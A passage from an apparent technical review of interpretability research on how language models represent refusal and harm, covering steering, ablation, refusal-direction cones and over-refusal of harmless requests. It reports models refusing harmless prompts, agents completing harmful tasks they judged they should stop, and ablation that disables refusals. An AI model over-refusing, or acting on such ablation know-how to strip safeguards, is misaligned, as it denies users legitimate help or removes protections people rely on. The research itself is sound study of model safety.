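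The annotators disagreed on 49 replies, or about 11%, which the paper describes as ambiguous cases of partial compliance. In one, a user asks how to "annihilate" bed bugs, and the model says it can't give specific pest control advice but offers general information. WildGuard labels this a refusal. A reply can open like a refusal and still go on to help, so the opening doesn't always show whether the model refused.

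The judge in the study of political questions uses a rubric with twelve categories of refusal. It recognises many replies that a phrase list would miss, including those that change the subject or give a distorted account. One category covers replies that decline the original task but help with an alternative. In an example from the rubric, the model won't write a campaign against hiring people with disabilities and sets out an inclusive campaign instead. The judge counts this as a refusal, just like a bare apology, so the confidence score doesn't measure how much useful material the reply contains.

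The opposite problem arises for replies that count as compliance. Marshall and colleagues print the start of Llama 3 8B's reply, at a setting of 0, to a request to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The reply opens by defining a botnet. It might go on to give instructions or only general information, and the label "not refused" would fit either.

These strength curves show that moving along one direction can change how often a model refuses, through a range of intermediate rates. None of them measures how much usable help the replies contain, so they don't show that moving along the direction can also change how much the model withholds. Models can write answers that leave out operational detail, as GPT-5's safety training encourages, but that doesn't mean the refusal direction controls the level of detail.

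To test this, researchers could sample many replies to one request at each of several steering strengths and grade each reply from 0 to 10 for usable help. Under the mixture account, in which steering only changes how often the model refuses, the grades would cluster near 0 and 10, and stronger steering would move replies from the upper cluster to the lower one. If the direction instead controls the amount of help in each reply, the grades would form a single cluster that moves down as steering gets stronger. Both patterns could have an average of 5, so the researchers would need to report the whole distribution.

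For the phishing request, they would also need to grade the two tasks separately, because a response that answers both in general terms and one that refuses only one of them could each score a 5.

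## Harmfulness and refusal as separate internal signals

The argument that a model must refuse all or nothing also assumes that the model has no usable information about harm beyond the projection of its activations onto the refusal direction. One test is to look for requests where the model's internal harm signal doesn't match its decision to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* does this with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

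### Before and after the closing template tokens

The researchers read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last template token before the reply. The model can attend to the whole request at both positions, and only template markers lie between them. Any difference between the two readings therefore comes from further processing by the model, not from new information about the request.

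They had reason to expect a difference because all three models refused fewer of the same harmful requests when the closing template tokens were missing. The models seem to form part of their decision to refuse while they process the template.

At each position and layer, the researchers averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model had refused, and separately those of harmless requests that it had answered. They then checked which average another activation $x$ resembled more, using cosine similarity. This is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is

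$$s(x) = \cos(x,\ \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(x,\ \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

A positive score places the request with the refused harmful ones. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average was $(5,\ 4)$ for the refused harmful requests and $(2,\ 0)$ for the harmless ones. The activation $(4,\ 1)$ has a cosine of 0.91 with the first average and 0.97 with the second, so its score is −0.06, which places it with the harmless requests.

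To tell whether this score tracks harm or refusal, the researchers applied it to harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. The harmless requests came from XSTest and contained alarming words. One asked how to "strangle options", a trading strategy, and Llama 3 replied that it couldn't provide information on how to do that.

| Mistake | At the last token of the request | At the last template token |
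|---|---|---|
| Model answered a harmful request | Resembles refused harmful requests | Resembles answered harmless requests |
| Model refused a harmless request | Resembles answered harmless requests | Resembles refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, the activations group mainly by whether the request is harmful, but by the last template token they group mainly by whether the model is about to refuse. When a model refuses a harmless request, it has often represented that request as harmless a few tokens earlier.

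These results are averages, and individual requests vary. The researchers also built a detector, Latent Guard, that uses the score at the end of a request to classify the request as harmful or harmless. It correctly classified 100% of the harmless requests that Llama 2 wrongly refused, 78.5% for Llama 3 and 91.6% for Qwen2. For harmful requests that the models wrongly answered, the figures were 93.9%, 59.3% and 54.6%. This is good evidence that Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse some requests they represent as harmless, but much weaker evidence that they answer requests they represent as harmful.

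### Two directions that both cause refusal

The researchers next computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request and a refusal direction from those at the last template token. In Llama 2, the average cosine between the two directions was about 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees. For comparison, the average cosine with the refusal direction was 0.57 for new requests that the model refused and −0.14 for those it answered.

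A low cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is weak evidence that they represent separate concepts, because the directions come from different token positions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows how much position matters in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The harmfulness direction at the end of the request had a cosine of 0.16 with a refusal direction from a later position. When both directions came from the end of the request, the cosine was 0.977, partly because the examples used to compute them overlapped.

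The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) finds that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Because a model has no single angle between them, evidence that they are separate has to come from their effects on the model.

Steering along either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at its most effective layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much smaller effect in Llama 2 and Qwen2. The researchers suggest that the harm signal influences whether a model refuses but is not always enough to cause a refusal.

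Because both directions lead to refusals, this experiment can't rule out that the harmfulness direction is just a weaker refusal direction.

### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

To separate the two possibilities, the researchers designed the reply inversion task. The prompt describes a user's request and asks whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. "Certainly" would normally open a helpful reply, but here it means the model judges the request harmful.

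If the harmfulness direction is a weaker refusal direction, adding it should push the model towards "No". If it represents harm, adding it should push the model towards "Certainly". The results for harmless requests were:

| Direction added | Reply to the request itself | Answer when asked if the request is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | Helps | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Refuses more often | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
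| Refusal | Refuses more often | Mostly stays at "No" |

For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction moved the model's answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

This is the strongest evidence that the directions are separate. They have similar effects on ordinary requests but opposite effects on the answer here, which two versions of the same signal would not have. In Qwen2 and Llama 3, directions computed at other nearby tokens had weaker effects on this task than the direction from the last token of the request.

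However, the main comparison applied the two directions to different sets of tokens. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question about harm. They added the refusal direction to all input tokens, including the template, because it had almost no effect when added only to the earlier ones. So when both are added to the same earlier tokens, the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement and the refusal direction does very little. This still supports a difference between the two directions, but not that they have opposite effects.

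Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Reblitz-Richardson tried the task on two other models. In Qwen2.5 14B, adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of the answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, it flipped 23% at first, but none in a more careful run that matched the steering strength and included a random direction for comparison. In that run, the harmfulness direction pushed answers slightly towards "safe".

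### Different kinds of harm

The harm signal also varies more across risk categories than the refusal signal does. In an appendix, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* computes a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each of several categories, using the CatQA set of harmful questions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence has an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the corresponding refusal direction averages 0.89. Harmfulness directions differ more across categories in Llama 3 and Qwen2 than in the older Llama 2.

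These differences affect the model's judgement. In the reply inversion task, the researchers subtracted different categories' harmfulness directions on requests involving hate, harassment or violence. When they subtracted the direction for the same category as the request, Qwen2 always answered "No" when asked whether the request was harmful. It answered "No" only 32% of the time with the political campaigning direction subtracted, and 52% with the average direction over all categories. But it also answered "No" 100% of the time with the adult content direction subtracted, so the model's categories may not match the dataset's labels.

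*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that refusal directions can also differ, particularly between refusals of harmful requests and refusals of incomplete or unsupported ones. The contrast in Qwen2 covers only refusals of harmful requests, where the refusal direction changes less with the type of harm than the harmfulness direction does.

Information about the type of harm is also available just before the reply. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear classifier to identify ten harm categories from the activation at the last prompt token, with an average AUROC of 0.937 on 982 harmful prompts. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random prompt from the category above a random prompt from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The split between harm at the end of the request and refusal at the last template token is therefore a matter of degree. The classifier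 already reached 0.903 in the model's first layer, which suggests that much of the category information comes from the words in the prompt.

### How the harm signal leads to refusal

Two signals can be separate even if one helps produce the other. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for such a link in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They started from sparse-autoencoder features that resemble the refusal direction and kept those with the largest effect on refusal.

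Yeo and colleagues did this for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and 10 in Llama appeared in every category, while others appeared only in some. Turning down the shared features weakened refusal much more than turning down the category-specific ones, even on requests from the matching category. They interpret the shared features as closely tied to refusal and the specific ones as representing types of harm, such as violence or drugs.

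They then turned down the harm features and measured the effect on the refusal features in later layers. The suppression rate was 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for random features. The harm features therefore feed into the refusal features. This result supports, by a different method, the view that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. However, the search began with features close to a refusal direction, so it could have missed harm information unconnected to refusal.

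*Differentiated Directional Intervention* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) also splits the single direction into one for detecting harm and one for carrying out the refusal. The paper is mainly about evading safety training, but the two directions need different treatment, which is consistent with their having different functions.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers, using a representation shared across languages. The change in activations that accompanies refusal grows in the later layers and is nearly orthogonal to the harm direction throughout (absolute cosine at most 0.10). This could explain why the model detects harm similarly across languages but refuses unevenly.

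The link between harm and refusal is stronger in some models than in others. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), when steering made Qwen2.5 and Mistral interpret inputs as harmful, they refused more than 93% of the time. If interpreting an input as harmful leads to refusal this reliably, a separate harm signal does little to widen the range of replies the model can give.

### What the refusal decision draws on

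Reblitz-Richardson asks whether a model's refusals depend on everything it represents about right and wrong or only on a narrower signal for harm. The study covers OLMo-3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, but the main causal test uses only OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training.

The first measurement concerns how much room there is at the decision position. Reblitz-Richardson uses the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a set of activations effectively occupies. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component, it is

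$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Two components with variances of 5 each give a ratio of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 1.2 because nearly all the variation lies along one component. At the decision position, the four models have ratios between 8.6 and 14.7. At positions within the text, the ratios are above 33 in the three models with reported figures.

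Activations at the decision position thus vary along fewer dimensions than those in the rest of the text, but along more than one. The ratio counts every kind of variation between prompts, so values of 8 to 15 do not mean that each model has 8 to 15 refusal directions. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction is among the directions with the least variance, so it contributes very little to the ratio.

For the causal test, Reblitz-Richardson wrote pairs of similar requests with opposite moral verdicts. One request might ask for help embezzling money from an employer, and the other for help handling the employer's money honestly. The experiment replaced part of the model's internal representation of one request with the corresponding part from the other, then measured how far this moved the projection onto the refusal direction. It also measured the effect on a second direction, which separates approving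 from disapproving moral judgements.

The replaced part grew from 1 to 16 directions, all chosen because they distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text. The table shows each effect as a share of the effect of replacing everything.

| Moral directions replaced | Share of the effect on refusal | Share of the effect on moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
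| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

The effect on moral judgement keeps growing as more moral information is replaced, but the effect on refusal levels off after three directions. Replacing a single harm direction produced 0.33 of the full effect on refusal, so adding wider moral content did not increase the effect beyond that of harm alone. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a signal for harm and not on most of what the model represents about morality.

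This conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the data. If one harm direction accounts for a third of the effect, the other two thirds must come from information that the study doesn't identify. The test also used only 42 pairs. On one summary measure, judgement and refusal differed by 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to settle whether they differ.

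A separate experiment on OLMo-3 suggests that moral judgement may affect refusal after all. Ablating the moral-judgement direction at one layer raised refusal of 100 harmful requests from 62% to 74%. Twelve requests changed from answered to refused, and none changed the other way. Ablating random directions changed nothing. The moral-judgement direction might carry moral information into the decision to refuse, or it might lie close to another part of the refusal mechanism.

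The other models also differ from OLMo-3:

- In Llama 3.1, replacing moral information had about the same relative effect on refusal (0.85) as on moral judgement (0.79), and a harm direction alone gave only 0.59. Refusal there seems to draw on broad moral content. Ablating the refusal direction also reduced the model's accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, so the two are not cleanly separate.
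- In Qwen2.5, the effect on refusal was 0.54, compared with 0.38 for harm alone. Refusal uses more than the single harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to show how much more.
- In GPT-OSS, the refusal direction measured during the model's written reasoning had a cosine of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with other moral content. This is only a correlation. The model's verdict also depends on its reasoning: when Reblitz-Richardson inserted text arguing that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all seven requests tested.

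OLMo-3's checkpoints also show that moral information and the refusal direction develop differently during training. Reblitz-Richardson computed a direction from harmful and harmless requests in the base model, as a possible precursor of refusal, and found that its cosine with the chat model's refusal direction was 0.155. Two unrelated directions in a space of this size would typically have a cosine of about 0.012, and a stricter baseline of random directions matching the variance of real activations gave values up to about 0.07. The precursor is therefore real but weak, and the cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 checkpoints late in pretraining.

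The first stage of chat training rotated the moral directions by about 40 degrees, so their cosine between the base model and the chat model is 0.757, compared with 0.155 for the refusal direction. The preprint instead compares 0.155 with 0.999, which is the cosine for the moral directions between stages within pretraining. The gap is therefore smaller than the preprint suggests, but still large. Most of the refusal direction formed during chat training, when most of the moral information was already in place.

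### Five levels of severity

If refusal follows a signal for harm, one might expect it to become more likely as requests get worse. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with a five-level ladder of requests in which the user's intent becomes more severe while the wording stays as similar as possible. For illustration, the requests could ask for help with planning a monthly budget, avoiding a low-balance fee, keeping cash deposits below the reporting threshold, hiding income from the tax authority and, at the top level, laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale.

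OLMo-3 refused 0%, 17%, 0%, 17% and 17% of the violating requests at the five levels, which is neither a gradual rise nor a clear jump. One refusal in six would give 17%, so the pattern could depend on very few replies. The model answers most requests even at the most severe level, which makes it a poor test of how refusal grows with severity.

Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS refuse harmful intent more often, but in different ways. Reblitz-Richardson found requests at three closely spaced levels of severity that Llama 3.1 refused 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-OSS came closer to all-or-nothing refusal, and only 5.6% of violating requests had refusal rates in the middle range. The two models could have similar harm signals and different thresholds or slopes, as in the logistic example. But the preprint doesn't show how the harm signal changes across the five levels, so it is unknown whether the signal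 rises gradually while refusal jumps.

### Separate does not mean more accurate

The largest independent test comes from Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They compared the same two token positions in 15 chat models from four developers, using prompts that one model refuses and another answers.

For models A and B, let $\pi_A$ be the probability that model A's harm score is higher for a prompt it refused than for one it answered, and define $\pi_B$ in the same way. The statistic is

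$$\Pi = \pi_A + \pi_B - 1$$

If the two models' harm scores match on each prompt, $\Pi$ is 0. A refused exactly the prompts that B answered, so a value of 0.6 for $\pi_A$ means 0.4 for $\pi_B$. If each model's score instead follows its own decision, both probabilities exceed 0.5 and $\Pi$ is positive. A score based on each model's probability of opening with a refusal gave a $\Pi$ of 0.45 to 0.49.

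Signals at the end of the request were largely independent of whether each model refused, while signals at the last template token varied with refusal. This confirms the difference between the two positions in many more models than the original study tested.

But the harm signal at the end of the request was not very reliable. In all 15 models, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked prompts by harm better than Latent Guard. More flexible classifiers trained on the activations only matched classifiers trained on the text alone. On reworded prompts, the signal also detected fewer harmful requests than the models' own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. The signal might mostly reflect the prompt's wording, and the models may share it because they all receive the same text.

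At the last template token, a detector caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for refusal. But this gain followed the models' own decisions, and part of it came from replies that refused or hedged without using a standard phrase. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also identified refusals by matching phrases, so some of its "answered" harmful requests may have been soft refusals. That could partly explain why these requests looked harmful at the end of the request, but not why they looked like answered requests a few tokens later.

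A model can also judge that it should stop a task and still carry it out. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where the pages they open contain a reason to stop. When asked separately about the same pages, models that reason before answering answered "stop" on 90% to 97% of harmful tasks and only 9% to 15% of matched harmless ones. Yet they carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful tasks, and in 81% to 89% of those cases they had answered "stop" when asked. These results measure behaviour, so they don't locate a harm signal in the activations.

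### What a separate harm signal allows

Several models appear to have more information about harm than their refusals express. Their activations can indicate that a refused request is harmless, or what type of harm it involves, when the refusal does not. This information is finer-grained than the refusal, but it may be less reliable for detecting harm. It stays available during the reply because every new token can attend to the activations of the request.

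For the phishing request, a model could therefore have a high projection onto the refusal direction and also represent the request as involving fraud, but it couldn't determine from these alone which part to decline. Suppose a second user asks for an explanation of how to impersonate a bank by email and for a finished email that warns customers about phishing. Here the explanation is harmful and the email is harmless. Both users' requests could have the same overall harm score and category, but the model should decline the email in the first and the explanation in the second.

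The experiments that separate harmfulness from refusal mostly use one activation to represent the whole request, and they derive their harmfulness directions from requests that are entirely harmful or entirely harmless. To refuse only the bank email, a model would need to connect the harm to the words that ask for it. Yeo and colleagues note that harm features often correspond to the particular token they activate on, which would be one way to make that connection.

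## What several refusal directions add

If a model has several refusal directions, every activation has a projection onto each of them, which could let the model refuse more selectively. One direction might make it refuse requests about fraud, and another requests about weapons. But two directions might also have the same effect, so that increasing the projection onto either one makes the model refuse everything. To distinguish these cases, we need to know what each direction changes, not just how many there are.

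### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for what they call concept cones, regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. A three-dimensional cone is like the corner of a room, where three edges meet at right angles. Any arrow from the corner into the room is a combination of steps forward along those edges, and in a concept cone every such arrow is a refusal direction.

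A cone with $N$ dimensions has $N$ edges $b_1, \dots, b_N$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Apart from the zero vector, it contains every vector of the form

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The cone contains $0.6\,b_1 + 0.8\,b_2$ but not $0.6\,b_1 - 0.8\,b_2$. Wollschläger and colleagues rule out negative coefficients because moving backwards along one edge could cancel the effect of moving forwards along another.

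Each direction in the cone has to meet both conditions in their definition of a refusal direction, one for steering and one for ablation. The steering condition, which they call monotonic scaling, is

$$\alpha_1 < \alpha_2 \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{refuse} \mid x + \alpha_1 r) \le P(\text{refuse} \mid x + \alpha_2 r)$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength.

The researchers report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, but the larger cones work less well in some models. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much less effective at five dimensions, and the benefit of adding dimensions stopped at four. In Qwen 2.5, the weakest directions got worse as the cones grew, and this happened faster in the smaller models, possibly because their activations have less room for a large cone. Activations have 1,536 entries in the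 1.5B version and 5,120 in the 14B version.

A cone is limited evidence against a single refusal direction, because a model can have a cone even if its refusals depend on only one direction. Suppose that a model's chance of refusing depends only on the projection onto $w = (0.71,\ 0.71)$. The directions $b_1 = (1,\ 0)$ and $b_2 = (0,\ 1)$ are at right angles, but steering by 10 along either one raises the projection onto $w$ by 7.1. Both directions pass the monotonic scaling test, as does every combination in the cone between them, so the model has a two-dimensional cone by that test.

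Ablation is the harder test. In the same example, the activation $(5,\ 5)$ has a projection of 7.1 onto $w$. Ablating $b_1$ leaves $(0,\ 5)$, with a projection of 3.5, or half the signal. With five edges spaced evenly around $w$, ablating one would remove only a fifth of the signal. The model would still refuse unless the signal was already close to the threshold.

In Qwen 2.5, nearly all directions in the larger cones caused refusals when added, but many were less effective when ablated. This partly fits the idea that refusal depends on one direction, in which case the edges of a large cone should be good at causing refusal and poor at stopping it. But a good number of directions passed the ablation test too. The one-direction example doesn't easily explain these, so they are the better evidence that refusal has more than one dimension.

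Even so, the method could not have found directions that make a model refuse different things. Wollschläger and colleagues note that they used the same target replies to search for every direction, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They report some evidence that different directions in Gemma 2 2B's cone matter for different prompts, but this evidence weakened when they compared more sampled replies.

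### Right angles and independence

Two directions at right angles may seem independent, since ablating one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged. If $r \cdot v = 0$, then

$$r \cdot \big(x - (v \cdot x)\,v\big) = r \cdot x$$

This holds only for the activation at that layer. The next layer computes its output from the whole activation, so the projection onto $v$ can change the projection onto $r$. Suppose a layer adds any positive projection onto $v$ to the projection onto $r$. An activation with projections of 2 onto $r$ and 3 onto $v$ then leaves the layer with a projection of 5 onto $r$. If someone ablates $v$ first, the projection onto $r$ stays at 2.

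Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction. They found a second refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction and ablated each in turn. In later layers, ablating either one weakened the other.

They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating one never changes how strongly the activations express the other, at any layer under study. For directions $r$ and $v$, the condition is

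$$\cos(x^{(l)}, r) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } v}, r) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(l)}, v) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } r}, v)$$

at every such layer $l$, where "without $v$" means that $v$ is ablated throughout the run.

The researchers found several directions that approximately meet this condition and still affect refusal far more than random directions do. Each new direction had to be independent of the earlier ones, and the effects weakened as more were found. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several directions together had a larger effect than ablating one, though each additional direction contributed less. By contrast, combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no improvement.

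This suggests that refusal in Gemma 2 2B has partly separate causes, though they may all lead to the same result. Several directions could each trigger refusal independently, just as several smoke detectors can set off one alarm. That would make refusal harder to disable, but it wouldn't make the model refuse differently depending on the request.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Researchers are more likely to find directions with different effects if their prompts call for different kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* takes this approach, using 11 sets of prompts that a model should not simply answer. Some are harmful. Others are incomplete or impossible to settle, require an ability the model may lack, such as transcribing audio, or treat the model as a person (for example, "Why did you hit me?"). A suitable response might be to ask for clarification, so "refusal"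 here covers more than declining harmful requests.

The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction at the decision position for each set. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions is typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes are closer, with a cosine of 0.92, while those for general harmful requests and incomplete requests have a cosine of 0.13. The directions form two groups, one for safety and content rules and one for requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

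These differences are too large to be sampling noise. When the researchers drew new prompts of the same kind, the new direction had a cosine above 0.95 with the old one. But the source of the prompts seems to matter. Two of the 11 directions come from general collections of harmful requests, and their cosine with each other is only 0.66. One of them has a cosine of 0.72 with the direction for questions that are impossible to settle, and the other has 0.31. The two directions with a cosine of 0.72 come from the same dataset, CoCoNot, so shared wording or format might explain part of their similarity.

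The researchers then steered three models strongly along each direction. They used the same test set as for the strength curves, on which the unsteered refusal rate was nominally 50%. Each cell gives the refusal rate on harmful prompts, then the over-refusal rate on harmless ones.

| Prompts used to compute the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (WildGuardMix) | 100%, 100% | 99%, 100% | 94%, 97% |
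| Harmful requests (CoCoNot) | 100%, 100% | 100%, 98% | 93%, 98% |
| Hate speech | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| Help with crimes | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| Inappropriate topics | 100%, 100% | 99%, 98% | 97%, 99% |
| Professional advice | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| XSTest, used to study over-refusal | 98%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 96%, 100% |
| Treating the model as a person | 100%, 97% | 88%, 85% | 96%, 100% |
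| Beyond the model's abilities | 98%, 97% | 92%, 90% | 97%, 100% |
| Impossible to settle | 96%, 93% | 97%, 93% | 97%, 90% |
| Incomplete requests | 92%, 94% | 65%, 70% | 50%, 47% |

Refusal and over-refusal rise together along every direction except the one for incomplete requests, which has a modest effect in Llama and essentially none in Qwen. None of the directions separates harmful from harmless prompts at these strengths.

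This pattern is why they compare the directions to a single control knob. The table makes the directions look slightly more alike than they are, because once a model refuses nearly everything, differences between them can't show. At lower strengths, the directions raise refusal at different rates.

The table also can't show whether steering along a direction increases refusals most for the matching kind of request, since it combines all the harmful prompts into one rate. Moderate steering along the direction for professional advice, for example, might make a model refuse medical questions more readily than requests for malware. Testing this would require separate refusal rates for each kind of prompt.

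### What ablation adds

Ablating one of the 11 directions doesn't stop every kind of refusal, so the directions aren't interchangeable. In Gemma, ablating one direction for harmful requests stopped nearly all refusals of hate speech, help with crimes and inappropriate topics. But the model still declined 45% of requests that were impossible to settle, exceeded its abilities or treated it as a person, and 34% of incomplete requests. It had declined all of these before the ablation. Some refusals therefore depend on more than the direction for harm.

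The single-kind directions had the opposite problem, showing that a direction can be sufficient to cause refusal without being necessary for it. Adding any of the 11 to Gemma's activations brought refusal of harmful prompts to at least 92%. Ablating them one at a time had little effect, and for ten of the 11, Gemma answered fewer than 5% of the prompts it had refused.

Weak ablation results don't prove that each kind of refusal has its own mechanism. In Gemma, ablating one direction from the WildGuardMix collection stopped under 2% of refusals, while ablating another from the same collection stopped most of them. The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of prompts, even within one kind of refusal.

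The researchers also computed directions from a mix of all 11 kinds. These stopped more refusals than most single-kind directions, which the researchers interpret as evidence for a shared component. In the summary, the share of refusals stopped is 70% to 87% across the three models, but the appendix averages for mixed directions are only 27% to 46%. The lower figures still support a shared component, but a less dominant one.

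A shared component could explain both sets of results. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation controls refusal and the other two affect only the wording. The directions $r_1 = (0.71,\ 0.71,\ 0)$ and $r_2 = (0.71,\ 0,\ 0.71)$ have a cosine of 0.5, in the middle of the typical range for the 11 directions. Steering by 10 along either one adds 7.1 to the first coordinate, so they make refusal equally likely. But ablating $r_1$ from the activation $(10,\ 0,\ 0)$ leaves 5 in the first coordinate, which might be enough for the model to keep refusing.

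### A shared core and different wording

To look for such a component, the researchers used sparse autoencoders at three layers of Gemma. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, then listed the top 1,000. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 features appeared on all 11 lists, and the researchers call these the shared core. The remaining features appear on only one or a few lists and correspond to particular subjects or ways of refusing, such as legal disclaimers or short replies that the request makes no sense.

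The size of this core may be inflated. Most of the lists use the same harmless prompts for comparison, which makes their rankings more similar. Only a small share of the 16,384 features is active at any one token, so many might never activate on these prompts and tie at a score of zero. If the lists run out of features with positive scores before they reach 1,000, the same tied features could fill the end of each one.

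Steering gives better evidence for the core. For each kind of refusal, the researchers averaged the directions of ten top features and steered Gemma along the average. This raised refusal of harmful prompts to between 71% and 100%, and over-refusal to between 65% and 100%. Random sets of features had much weaker and less consistent effects.

A shared feature may not have one fixed meaning either. The researchers had GPT-4 label features based on the prompts that activated them most. When GPT-4 was given prompts of many kinds, it labeled one feature as being about harmful public communications. When it was given only prompts beyond the model's abilities, it labeled the same feature as being about unsupported media formats.

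The directions differ most clearly in the reasons that steered models give. The researchers steered each model on 25 harmful prompts that it already refused, and a language model classified the replies. The table gives the most common type of reply and its share.

| Direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | Inability, 100% | Harm, 48% | Harm, 64% |
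| Beyond the model's abilities | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |
| Impossible to settle | Inability, 92% | Harm, 48% | Inability, 80% |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| The other seven | Harm, 56–100% | Harm, 68–92% | Harm, 96–100% |

Steering a model along different refusal directions changes the reason it gives for refusing, but it still refuses. When a user asks how to steal money from an old lady, steering along the direction for incomplete requests makes the model reply that it doesn't understand, even though the request is clear. Steering along the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities makes it reply that it has no body. The effect is strong in Gemma, less consistent in Qwen and weaker in Llama.

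These directions could also reflect the prompts' subjects. The researchers sorted the prompts into 18 subject areas and found that every kind of refusal covers many of them. They then rewrote prompts to keep the subject but change the kind of refusal they called for, computed new directions, and steered Gemma on 50 harmful prompts. In the clearest case, replies that cited an inability rose from 6 to 26. Three rewrites towards safety raised the number that cited harm from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two others had no measurable effect.

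The researchers conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing rather than the subject. The first rewrite supports this, but the other five show a small effect or none.

### The smallest number that works

Cones show how many directions can each control refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that together give reliable control. A behaviour has a steering dimensionality of $t$ if control improves as researchers add directions up to $t$, but improves little or not at all after that.

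To measure control, they check whether each reply shows the behaviour and whether it is coherent. Let $M_i$ be 1 if reply $i$ is a refusal and $Q_i$ be 1 if it is coherent, with 0 otherwise. The scores for $n$ replies are

$$S_{\text{add}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i Q_i, \qquad S_{\text{ablate}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - M_i)\, Q_i$$

Suppose steering makes a model refuse 80 of 100 harmless requests, but 10 of those refusals are gibberish. Only coherent refusals count, so its score is 70%. Coherence matters here because removing more dimensions also removes more of what the model needs to write properly.

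The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with one, two, three and five dimensions. For refusals of harmful requests, one dimension was enough to cause refusal and to stop it, and more dimensions added little. Different methods of extracting a direction gave different directions that worked about equally well.

They also studied "refusal in general contexts", where an instruction tells the model to refuse every request, even a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Five dimensions were not enough for this kind of refusal. In Llama, the effect of adding directions levelled off at about three dimensions with one extraction method, and ablation remained ineffective. In Qwen, ablation changed some refusals but made many replies incoherent. Directions extracted from harmful requests did little to stop these instructed refusals.

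The contrast fits the finding that ablating a harm direction leaves other kinds of refusal partly intact, but it is weaker evidence that general refusal needs many dimensions. A model that refuses because of an instruction is following that instruction, so stopping the refusal means making it disobey. Wang and colleagues also computed the safety directions at the end of the prompt but the general ones at the end of a finished reply. A direction that separates finished refusals from finished answers might be a poor way to control whether the model starts refusing.

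They also never found a sufficient number of dimensions. The number needed could be six or sixty, or a linear method might not work at all.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

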